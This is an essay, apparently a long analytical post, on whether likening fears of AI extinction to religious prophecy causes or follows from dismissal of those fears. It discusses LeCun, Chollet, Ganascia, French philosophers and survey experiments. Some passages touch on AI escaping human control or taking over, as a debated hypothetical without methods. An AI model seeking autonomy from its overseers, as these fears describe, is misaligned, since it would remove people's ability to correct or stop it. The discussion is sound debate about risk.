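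A warning can also come early without being wrong. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, then gives the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg, but the patient takes each dose and is fine. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander thinks people make the same mistake when they mock those who worried about earlier, weaker AI systems.

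The example depends on the danger rising with the dose. AI systems are becoming more capable, and Alexander is right that it would be surprising if they never became able to do serious harm, such as hacking important systems. The analogy can't settle whether they would also escape human control, which is the point in dispute, but it does show why a run of harmless systems is weak evidence that a much more powerful one would be harmless too.

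### Nobody would record a correct prediction

If someone had correctly predicted human extinction, nobody would be left to record that they were right. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses this point against Briggs and suggests that, for all we know, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job". The idea comes from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which argued more carefully that people who estimate the risk of asteroids or supervolcanoes from history systematically underestimate catastrophes that leave no observers.

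The philosopher Teruji Thomas makes a strong case against that claim in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette a hundred times and lives. They could never have observed their own death, but they should still suspect that the gun is empty, because survival is much more likely if it is. In the same way, humanity's survival is some evidence that the world is not extremely dangerous.

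One reader of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* made the point with a biased coin. Someone flips it hundreds of times, and if it ever comes up heads, they may paint a blue tile red. People who end up with a blue tile will have seen fewer heads than average. They should still estimate the coin's bias by counting heads, since the tile tells them nothing more about it once they have the count. The essay's defender replied that a person can see a red tile but can't observe their own extinction. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should change the estimate.

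This excuse doesn't apply to most of the predictions on Thelot's list. If Christ had returned when the Millerites expected him, for example, many people would have been alive to notice.

### Would people believe it anyway?

A debunking argument explains a belief by a cause that has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. One candidate is the ancient anxieties Thelot describes. Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium proposes another, a popular and political demand for stories about technological doom. Intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went to an extreme. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, with careful caveats. Activists and journalists spread that description without the caveats, and after twenty or thirty years the public gets bored.

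*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that some people who fear doom have something like a traumatised infant inside them, which can cry only by making the whole world look horrifying. When such people meet, they confirm one another's horror, but nobody comforts the infant, so it cries louder. This may be true of some people, but it would be hard to show that it is true of AI researchers in general.

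Even a correct theory of this kind has a limited effect, as some arithmetic shows. Laplace thought that people could calculate the weight of a witness's word, and devoted a chapter of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* to the subject. The usual method today is to ask how much more likely the testimony would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

In an invented example, a reader gives AI doom a 5% chance, or odds of 5 to 95. A group of experts then says the danger is real. If experts are four times as likely to say this when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds become 20 to 95, and the reader's estimate rises to 20 out of 115, or about 17%.

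Suppose a critic shows that these experts would have been almost as worried anyway, because of their anxieties or their friends, so their warning is only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The 5 parts then become 6 instead of 20, and the reader's probability that the danger is real is 6 out of 101, or about 6%.

So even a very successful debunking takes the reader almost back to 5%, not to zero. If a man shouts "fire" every night, his shouting is no longer much evidence of a fire, but it isn't evidence that the building is fireproof either. A critic who concludes that AI is safe needs separate evidence for that. Without it, the critic is close to what Alexander calls the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", the step from having no idea what will happen to believing that everything will be fine.

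The calculation also covers only testimony. The claim that training may not give a system the right goals is true or false regardless of its supporters' childhoods. A reader who has examined that claim and found it convincing still has grounds to believe it after the debunking. Debunking matters more to readers who can't check the technical argument. It could also undermine the original 5% if the reader got that number from the same experts.

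A critic also has to show that the proposed cause actually produces the forecasts. If anxiety alone drove them, they shouldn't change much in response to evidence. Two of the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027* have moved their dates both earlier and later, which looks more like reasoning from data, though they could be doing it badly.

### Dismissal has causes too

The laïcité hypothesis is itself a debunking argument against the critics of AI doom. If French scientists dismiss AI doom because they learned from their culture to distrust anything that resembles religion, their dismissal is weaker evidence that the danger isn't real.

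The same invented numbers can also be used for dismissals. A reader who puts the chance that the danger is real at 5% hears eminent scientists dismiss it. If the scientists are four times as likely to dismiss an unreal danger as a real one, the reader's estimate falls to about 1.3%. If the scientists' upbringing explains most of the dismissal and the ratio is only 1.2, the estimate falls only to about 4.2%. Readers who discount the warnings because of Silicon Valley's culture should be ready to discount the dismissals because of French culture, if the evidence for a cultural cause is equally good.

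Dismissal can have commercial causes as well. Andreessen invests in AI, and LeCun was working for Meta when he spoke of apocalyptic cults. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited reputable scientists to call on if someone linked their products to a hazard. Those companies were in other industries, and several AI companies have publicly warned of extinction, so the pattern doesn't fully apply to AI. Still, companies can profit from false reassurance as much as from false alarms.

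None of this bears on the critics' technical arguments. LeCun's view that language models offer no path to human-level intelligence is right or wrong regardless of his employer or schooling. Exchanges about motives can also go on indefinitely. A sceptic can say that people love to panic, and a worried person can reply that people ignored the dangers of tobacco and leaded petrol for decades. Both are right, but neither observation helps much in judging whether AI is dangerous.

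### What the comparison is good for

Religious movements that predicted the end have left a long record of how such groups go wrong. In light of that record, it is reasonable to ask who gains money, followers or influence from a warning. The answer should affect how much weight we give the word of the person making the warning, as in the calculation above, but not how much we give an argument that other people can check.

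How much a failed prediction should reduce trust also depends on its date and probability. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander advises losing trust quickly in people who give high probabilities to things that don't happen, and slowly in people who give low ones. One forecaster might put the chance of catastrophe at 90% within five years, and another at 10% over a century, spread evenly. Suppose a listener compares each forecaster separately with a sceptic who says there is no risk, and starts out thinking the two sides equally likely to be right. After five years without a catastrophe, the listener should give the first forecaster only about a 9% chance of being right, but the second still nearly 50%. Treating both as failed prophets ignores most of the information in their forecasts.

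The second forecaster is harder to prove wrong, which is a legitimate worry. Landau-Taylor points out that careful writers speak only of possible scenarios, so events never refute them, while the vivid version reaches the public backed by their authority. His best example is the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists set at seven minutes to midnight in 1947. The clock shows how worried they are but gives no date or probability, so it is hard to say what could prove it wrong.

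Landau-Taylor proposes withholding belief until someone supplies an argument with no critical step missing. That standard is sensible for the claim that everyone will almost certainly die, but too strict for the claim that the risk is high enough to justify precautions. An engineer can close a bridge without proving that it will fall. For either claim, forecasters can at least name an observation that would lower their estimate, and critics who are sure that AI can never threaten humanity should be able to name one that would raise theirs.

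## Does the analogy cause dismissal or follow from it?

A weak reason for disbelieving something can still be somebody's real reason. Likeness to a religion is poor evidence against AI doom, but a French reader may dismiss the danger because of it anyway. Another reader may dismiss the danger on technical grounds and only then start calling it a cult. Four tests could help to tell these readers apart:

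1. Order: did a critic object to the technical claims before comparing the belief to a religion?
2. Separation: do some people accept the comparison and still fear a catastrophe, and do others dismiss the fear without making the comparison?
3. Revision: when a technical objection goes out of date, does the religious label go with it?
4. Experiment: do readers believe a warning less when somebody labels it a cult or a prophecy?

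### Order: what the critics objected to first

LeCun's objections are the easiest to place in time. In February 2014, soon after LeCun became head of Facebook's AI laboratory, Piatetsky (2014) asked him in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* whether we would reach Kurzweil's singularity. LeCun expected machines to rival human intelligence eventually, but he didn't really believe in the singularity. He said that progress that looks exponential may be following a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then levels off. He compared AI researchers to drivers in thick fog who think they are on a highway when they are in a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end.

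LeCun also said that futurists have an incentive to make bold predictions, particularly when they want them to be true. He was explaining a belief by its motive, as people who use the religion analogy often do, but he didn't mention religion.

That objection was to the singularity, not to extinction. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador addressed the fear of a takeover in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), arguing that AI never needed to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and no impulse to dominate others. In June 2023 LeCun told a press event in Paris that the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He said that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people who realised a system was unsafe wouldn't build it.

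The phrase "apocalyptic cult" appears in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, about nine years after LeCun's first technical objection, but only in the magazine's introduction. LeCun's own answers are about engineering and animals. He says that jets became safe through decades of careful work, and that AI can too. He would hard-wire objectives into a system so that it couldn't produce output that broke its guardrails. He adds that orangutans are smart but have no desire to dominate anybody.

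These arguments have problems unrelated to religion. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind safe flying killed thousands of passengers, and a mistake that killed everybody would leave no one to learn from it. The orangutan example may even support the other side, because people have cleared much of the orangutans' forest for other uses without wanting to dominate them.

Chollet published his main technical argument in 2017, in an essay against the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI will improve itself faster and faster. In the summary that Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He says that our environment, more than our brains, currently limits what we can do, and that most human intelligence is stored outside our heads,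 in civilisation. If Chollet is right, a machine with a much better brain would soon run into the same limits.

The essay also hints at the later label. Chollet wrote that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners "almost supernatural capabilities". MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, quoted this line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) and answered that it was a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. Chollet's phrase makes the belief sound silly, but he could have removed it without changing his argument about the environment. He made his remark about "eschatological cults" at least five years later, in response to members of PauseAI, which began in 2023.

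It is harder to tell whether the analogy or the dismissal came first for Ganascia. He called the singularity a myth in the title of his 2017 book and asked in the subtitle whether we should fear artificial intelligence, so the comparison and the question about danger appeared together. But he had worked on AI for decades and had published a book about it, *L'Âme-machine*, in 1990, so he had opinions about what machines could do long before he wrote about the singularity.

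Ganascia relies on the comparison more than the other two do, because he uses the "ancestral myth" of the rebellious creature to explain why people are afraid. But his claim that machines have only the intelligence people give them doesn't depend on the myth.

| Critic | Earliest known technical objection | Earliest known religious comparison | Does the technical argument stand without the comparison? |
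|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 2014 (singularity), 2019 (takeover) | 2023 | Yes |
| Chollet | 2017 | 2017 (a hint), 2023 or later (explicit) | Yes |
| Ganascia | 2017, and probably much earlier | 2017 | Yes, but the myth explains why people are afraid |

These dates favour the rival account, in which critics reject AI doom first and compare it to religion afterwards. Aron followed the same order with communism, criticising it in 1938 but making "secular religion" central to his case only in 1955.

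However, the order in which people publish ideas is weak evidence of the order in which they had them. LeCun was answering an interviewer's question about how far AI would go, and a new laboratory director might well avoid saying "cult" in public. All three men are also AI researchers, so it would be surprising if they had no technical objections. The same comparison can't be made for a newspaper columnist who has no technical opinions to publish. The dates are therefore slight evidence about scientists and almost no evidence about their readers.

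### Separation: Dupuy's prophet who wants to be wrong

Noticing a religious form in a belief does not always make it less credible. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who trained as an engineer and taught philosophy at the École polytechnique and at Stanford, deliberately presents catastrophe as prophecy and still fears it. His *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) is about environmental and industrial disasters, though, not AI escaping human control.

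Dupuy observes that people can know a disaster is coming without believing it. His example comes from the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible, yet quickly felt ordinary once it began. Dupuy concludes that a catastrophe becomes believable only when it happens, which is too late to prevent it. He therefore criticises the precautionary principle for assuming that scientific uncertainty stops people from acting. In his view, more research won't help people who already know the facts but can't believe them.

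His remedy comes from Hans Jonas, one of the philosophers Lecourt counted among the catastrophists. Jonas wrote that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it would be very unjust to mock them when it doesn't come. But a prophet who prevents the doom has made a false prophecy. If listeners expect him to prevent it, they have no reason to worry, so they do nothing and the doom comes. The biblical Jonah ran away from his mission to Nineveh because he suspected that God would spare the city, and he was furious when God did.

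Dupuy tries to resolve this puzzle by distinguishing two ways of thinking about time. In the "time of history", the past is fixed and the future branches into many possibilities. A disaster that people prevent was therefore only ever a possibility, and he thinks possibilities don't frighten people enough. In the "time of the project", people treat the future as fixed and work backwards from it to decide what to do now. His model is French economic planning after the Second World War. The planners described a future attractive and credible enough for companies to invest in, and that investment helped bring it about.

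Enlightened catastrophism reverses this planning by presenting a future repulsive enough that nobody wants it and credible enough that people act to prevent it. But acting on a forecast of disaster makes it false, and then people stop believing it, whereas acting on a forecast of growth helps make it true. Dupuy's answer is to leave room for an accident, so that people treat the disaster as their fate but remain slightly uncertain whether it will strike. He has in mind nuclear deterrence during the Cold War, when neither side could rule out a mistake that would start a war nobody wanted, and the fear of one made both careful.

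In a later book he retells a story by Günther Anders in which Noah, tired of warning people who won't listen, dresses in mourning. When a crowd asks who has died, Noah says that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build an ark, so that what Noah said will become false.

Dupuy's method works only for people who already know which disaster to fear. It can't help them choose between AI and an asteroid, and a society that treated every forecast of the end as its fate could do little else. The method may also backfire, since the PauseAI members in the screenshots that LeCun and Chollet reacted to already imagined a future that was both repulsive and credible, and one of them wrote of having trouble focusing, according to The Decoder.

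Still, Dupuy shows that a French intellectual can recognise a prophecy and treat it as a reason to act. He is a poor test of secular culture because he learned much from the Catholic thinker René Girard. A better test is someone who wants to remove all theology from philosophy.

### Separation: Vioulac's gnostics and his catastrophe

In *Géopolitique de l'apocalypse*, an essay for the journal Le Grand Continent, the philosopher Jean Vioulac (2025) treats science as the standard of truth and calls for completing the "déthéologisation" (removal of theology) of philosophy. If secular conviction made people distrust anything that resembles an apocalypse, Vioulac should be a sceptic.

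He does use the analogy as a criticism, counting a belief's religious form against it, but his target is Silicon Valley's hopes. He calls its techno-libertarianism a gnosticism and a doctrine of salvation that would rescue an elite through technology. He argues that people now give technical progress exactly the status that divine providence once had, thinking of it as unstoppable and bound to do good, and treating any attempt to contain it as heresy. He compares Elon Musk's plans for Mars to the "new earth" of the Book of Revelation. He also objects that Peter Thiel's philosophy of history depends on a theological scheme that Thiel hasn't examined.

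Vioulac nevertheless keeps the word "apocalypse", which comes from the Greek for unveiling. He uses it for catastrophes that reveal something about the civilisation that produced them, such as Verdun, Auschwitz, Hiroshima and Chernobyl. He says the concept describes what such events have already shown and isn't a prophecy. As evidence, he puts annual deaths at 9 million from air pollution and 1.8 million from chemical water pollution, which he says is as deadly as the Second World War. The war killed something like 10 to 13 million people a year, so the comparison is about right.

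Vioulac sometimes applies religious vocabulary to both sides. Bruckner had accused the pessimists of being religious, and Vioulac returns the accusation by calling the defenders of the present economy "thuriféraires", the people who carry the incense in church. His footnote points to Bruckner's pamphlet against the fanatics of the apocalypse.

Vioulac describes a different catastrophe from the one in the AI doom argument. He blames industrial capitalism and treats AI as the latest stage in a long transfer of human abilities to machines, which now includes speech. He quotes the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who said in 1955 that computing was much more dangerous for people than the atomic bomb. Vioulac worries about people letting machines speak, think and decide for them, which is much closer to the gradual version of AI doom than to a sudden takeover.

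Legrand (2022) had already criticized an earlier book by Vioulac on grounds unrelated to religion. In *A Catastrophic History of the World*, Legrand doubted that Vioulac's account would lead to anything except another catastrophic discourse with no prospect of a solution.

Kammerer and Pièces et main d'œuvre, who agree on little else, also find religious themes in forecasts that they take seriously. These writers show that a French intellectual can notice these themes without becoming less worried. But they all thought about the comparison at length, and someone who hears "cult" on the radio may react differently.

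### Separation: dismissal without religion

Many people dismiss AI doom without comparing it to religion. LeCun did so until at least June 2023. Taylor reports that at a meeting of chief executives at Yale that month, 58% of the 119 who answered a survey said that AI could never destroy humanity and that they were "not worried". The respondents ran companies such as Walmart and Coca-Cola, and few are likely to have got their attitude from laïcité.

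In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price discusses two articles from the summer of 2023. An editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today, and called stories about existential risk "fearmongering". A week later the Washington Post was similarly dismissive, but it quoted critics who said that such claims "sound closer to a religion than research". Nature had reached much the same conclusion without comparing the claims to religion.

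*Nature*'s complaint is a version of the distraction argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out this argument as the claim that talk of extinction has effects, including more hype and investment in AI, that distract people from harms AI is causing now. The paper suggests a simpler explanation for the investment, that ChatGPT attracted it and also made people worry about extinction. Even if the argument were sound, it would show only that talking about extinction has harmful effects, not that extinction is unlikely.

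Some dismissals may not depend on a low probability of doom either. LeCun called a "hard takeoff", in which AI surpasses human abilities almost at once, "utterly impossible". A commenter quoted in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* thought the phrase too strong, but read LeCun's wider position as more moderate. On that reading, the problem looks manageable, so developers should push ahead and reconsider if things start to look bad. Someone with that view would oppose strict precautions today even without being sure that AI is safe.

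Some people dismiss AI doom for reasons other than the religious analogy, so the analogy is not necessary for dismissal. It could still be enough to lead others to dismiss AI doom.

### Revision: what critics did when AI improved

It is easiest to see what a critic's view depends on after its stated grounds have weakened, and by late 2026 several had. On 2 December 2026, as the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had worked for decades on whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, ordinary space with infinitely many directions) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than a single point, into itself. The paper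 constructs a counterexample, which proves that the answer is no. According to the blog, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and proof-checking software accepted a formal version.

A month earlier, METR, an evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

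Ganascia's claim that machines have only the intelligence people give them is now hard to maintain, since nobody gave Claude the proof. He could reply that people gave Claude the training that produced the proof. But then the claim no longer limits what machines can do, so it is no longer a reason to feel safe. Ganascia does not seem to have published a revision of the claim.

METR's finding also bears on Chollet's argument, because AI that speeds up AI research is the first part of the feedback loop he doubted would amount to much. Doubling the pace falls short of an intelligence explosion, though, and bottlenecks could still appear. Chollet has softened his position somewhat. He changed "impossibility" to "implausibility" in the title of his 2017 essay, and in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did well on a test of unfamiliar puzzles he had designed, he called the result a surprising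 and important advance. It isn't clear whether he still uses the word "cult".

LeCun's objection has become narrower. In 2023 he admitted that the success of language models had surprised him and others in the field, but he called them an "off-ramp" from the highway to intelligent machines. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) gives his current reasons. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word, because the number of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. A "pure" language model also has no model of the world that it could use to plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal. Since no training set covers every question, a model that has seemed brilliant can suddenly give a stupid answer.

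LeCun concedes that some systems now generate many candidate answers and pick the best one. He calls this a very primitive form of search and says such systems are no longer pure language models. He may be right about how to classify them, but the danger depends on what they can do. In May 2026 he said that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*. By December, after the invariant subspace proof, that was plainly wrong about mathematics, though it may still hold for the physical world.

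His second line of defence doesn't depend on AI being weak. He is sure that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he told Manyika that "we will still be their boss". He compared the relationship to the one between a PhD adviser and a student, but noted that the student is supposed to become autonomous in the end. People who fear AI doom suspect that machines will become autonomous too.

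In the Axios interview, LeCun called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and worried about high-school students who were depressed from reading about them, but the article doesn't mention cults. A few weeks later at VivaTech, he used religious history against people who want to restrict open models. So by 2026 he was applying the religious language to a different group, while still holding a narrower version of his technical doubts about language models.

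This isn't the result we would expect if secular culture led to dismissal, but it doesn't refute that explanation. Testing it would require finding a French critic who admits that the technical objections have failed, and seeing whether they keep the religious label. LeCun isn't a suitable test case because he doesn't think the objections have failed.

Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, changed their minds about the danger. When TIME asked LeCun why he disagreed with them, he described the disagreement as one about machines. He said that Hinton thought language models were smarter than LeCun did and was a little more optimistic about how they might lead to human-level AI. He then rejected Hinton's inference that a more intelligent machine would want to take over.

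### Experiment: labels and warnings

No published experiment appears to have tested whether calling a warning about AI a cult or a prophecy makes people believe it less. In the closest work, *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021) ran four studies on whether calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" makes people doubt it.

In the first study, 170 Americans read ten statements, such as one about government agencies recruiting journalists to spread propaganda. Half read that the statements were "conspiracy theories" and half that they were "ideas". The label made no difference to how much people agreed with the statements. One of the other measures differed slightly between the groups, but Douglas and colleagues treated this difference with caution because they had run so many tests. The psychologist Michael Wood had found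 no effect in two similar experiments in 2016.

The remaining studies tested whether disbelief leads people to use the label. Among 199 people, those who believed a statement less were more inclined to call it a conspiracy theory. In two further experiments, with 150 and 151 people, the researchers varied how believable the statements were, and participants preferred the label for the less believable ones. Disbelief therefore led to the label, and on the rival account, disbelief in AI doom likewise leads people to compare it to millenarian religion.

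When the researchers asked what the study had called the statements, 43 people got it wrong, and 42 of them were in the group that had read about "ideas". Those 42 remembered "conspiracy theories", although nobody had used the phrase with them. Readers of an extinction warning may likewise think of religion before any critic suggests it, in which case adding the label would change little. But people supplying the label themselves doesn't seem to explain why the two groups in the study responded alike, because the groups still did not differ after the researchers removed those 43 people.

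Applying these findings directly to France would be risky. The first study was big enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. "Conspiracy theory" is also an insult almost everywhere, while "religion" is a compliment to many Americans and may be closer to an insult to some Parisians. Douglas also thinks people may use such labels to make others more sceptical, according to PsyPost's *Psychology study explores how labeling an idea a conspiracy theory impacts its credibility*. People may have this aim even if the labels don't have that effect.

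Two larger projects measured responses to catastrophe more directly, but neither used a religious label. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in topic but not in style.

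The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A similar question on a ten-point scale gave a weaker result that wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests. Concern about immediate harms didn't fall consistently. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that was borderline significant after correction and didn't recur in the third experiment.

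The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi count against Alombert and Azaïs's complaint that extinction stories push out other worries, at least in individual readers' minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open whether the stories affect funding, regulation or institutional agendas. The experiments also show that ordinary readers don't automatically reject warnings of extinction. But Hoes and Gilardi tested no French readers and didn't ask whether anyone found the headlines religious. Some readers may have found them religious and believed them less, despite the average increase.

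The other project studied people who believe that the world will end. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues describe six pilot studies with 2,079 participants and a preregistered study of 1,409 Americans. About a third of the Americans expected the end within their lifetime. The researchers measured five aspects of such beliefs: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much control a person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each participant then read about one category of global risk. PsyPost reports that the technological category included unregulated AI.

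People who thought that the end was near and that humans were causing it saw more risk and supported more extreme action to prevent it, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. People who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and a role for themselves in bringing it about, can tolerate threats that distress others. A critic who calls both those who blame humans and those who see divine control "apocalyptic" is using one word for people with opposite attitudes to prevention.

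The results also seem to conflict with LeCun's complaint that prophecies of doom make people give up, though supporting action in a survey is easier than taking it. Billet himself says that dread of a climate apocalypse saps young people's motivation to act.

Billet's team randomly assigned which risk people read about, but not their beliefs about the end of the world, so the study can't show that those beliefs caused their attitudes. It also measured how people's own apocalyptic beliefs relate to their attitudes, while the French claim is about people who hear someone else's forecast and take it for an apocalypse.

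### How the label and the dismissal could feed each other

The analogy can be both a cause and a consequence of dismissal. A critic rejects AI doom on technical grounds and calls it a religion. The label then gives the critic a reason to stop reading the technical arguments, since few people follow the doctrines of a group they consider a cult. As a result, the critic doesn't revisit the original objection as AI improves. Kammerer made a similar complaint in 2013, saying that philosophers were interpreting the singularity as a symptom and hardly ever assessing it.

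If the analogy causes dismissal, outdated technical claims and religious language should appear together. Leroux and Larivée fit this pattern, since their 2025 article combined talk of messiahs with an outdated view of what AI can do, and drew on Ganascia's 2017 book for both. But this may only be because people who write outside their own field often rely on old books. LeCun doesn't fit the pattern, because he used the religious label and kept arguing about architectures.

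Causes unrelated to religion could produce the same dismissals. LeCun told TIME that there was "no question" that working at Meta coloured his opinion to some extent. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is building systems to overcome the limits he sees in language models, so he has a commercial interest in those limits being real. In an interview with Axios, he advised people not to listen to chief executives because they have a vested interest in what they sell. Axios mentioned his company but did not compare his position with theirs.

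Fear of death may also contribute to dismissal. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people partly because people avoid thinking about their own mortality and underestimate exponential growth. The paper tested messages on 1,063 people and recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If this is right, many readers will turn away from extinction warnings before they notice any resemblance to millenarian religion.

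Technical training may also explain the dismissal. In his 2014 interview, LeCun listed five earlier waves of AI, from perceptrons to support vector machines, that had each brought wild optimism and then a backlash. Someone who has lived through several of these waves has reason to distrust the next forecast, whether or not they went to school in France. But Hinton and Bengio lived through much of the same history and now think the danger is serious, so training alone doesn't explain the dismissal either.

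Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, only Yann LeCun grew up in France, and only he dismisses the danger from AI. Yoshua Bengio was born in Paris but moved to Montréal as a boy. The comparison is almost a natural experiment, but LeCun was also working for Meta, which could explain his view as well.
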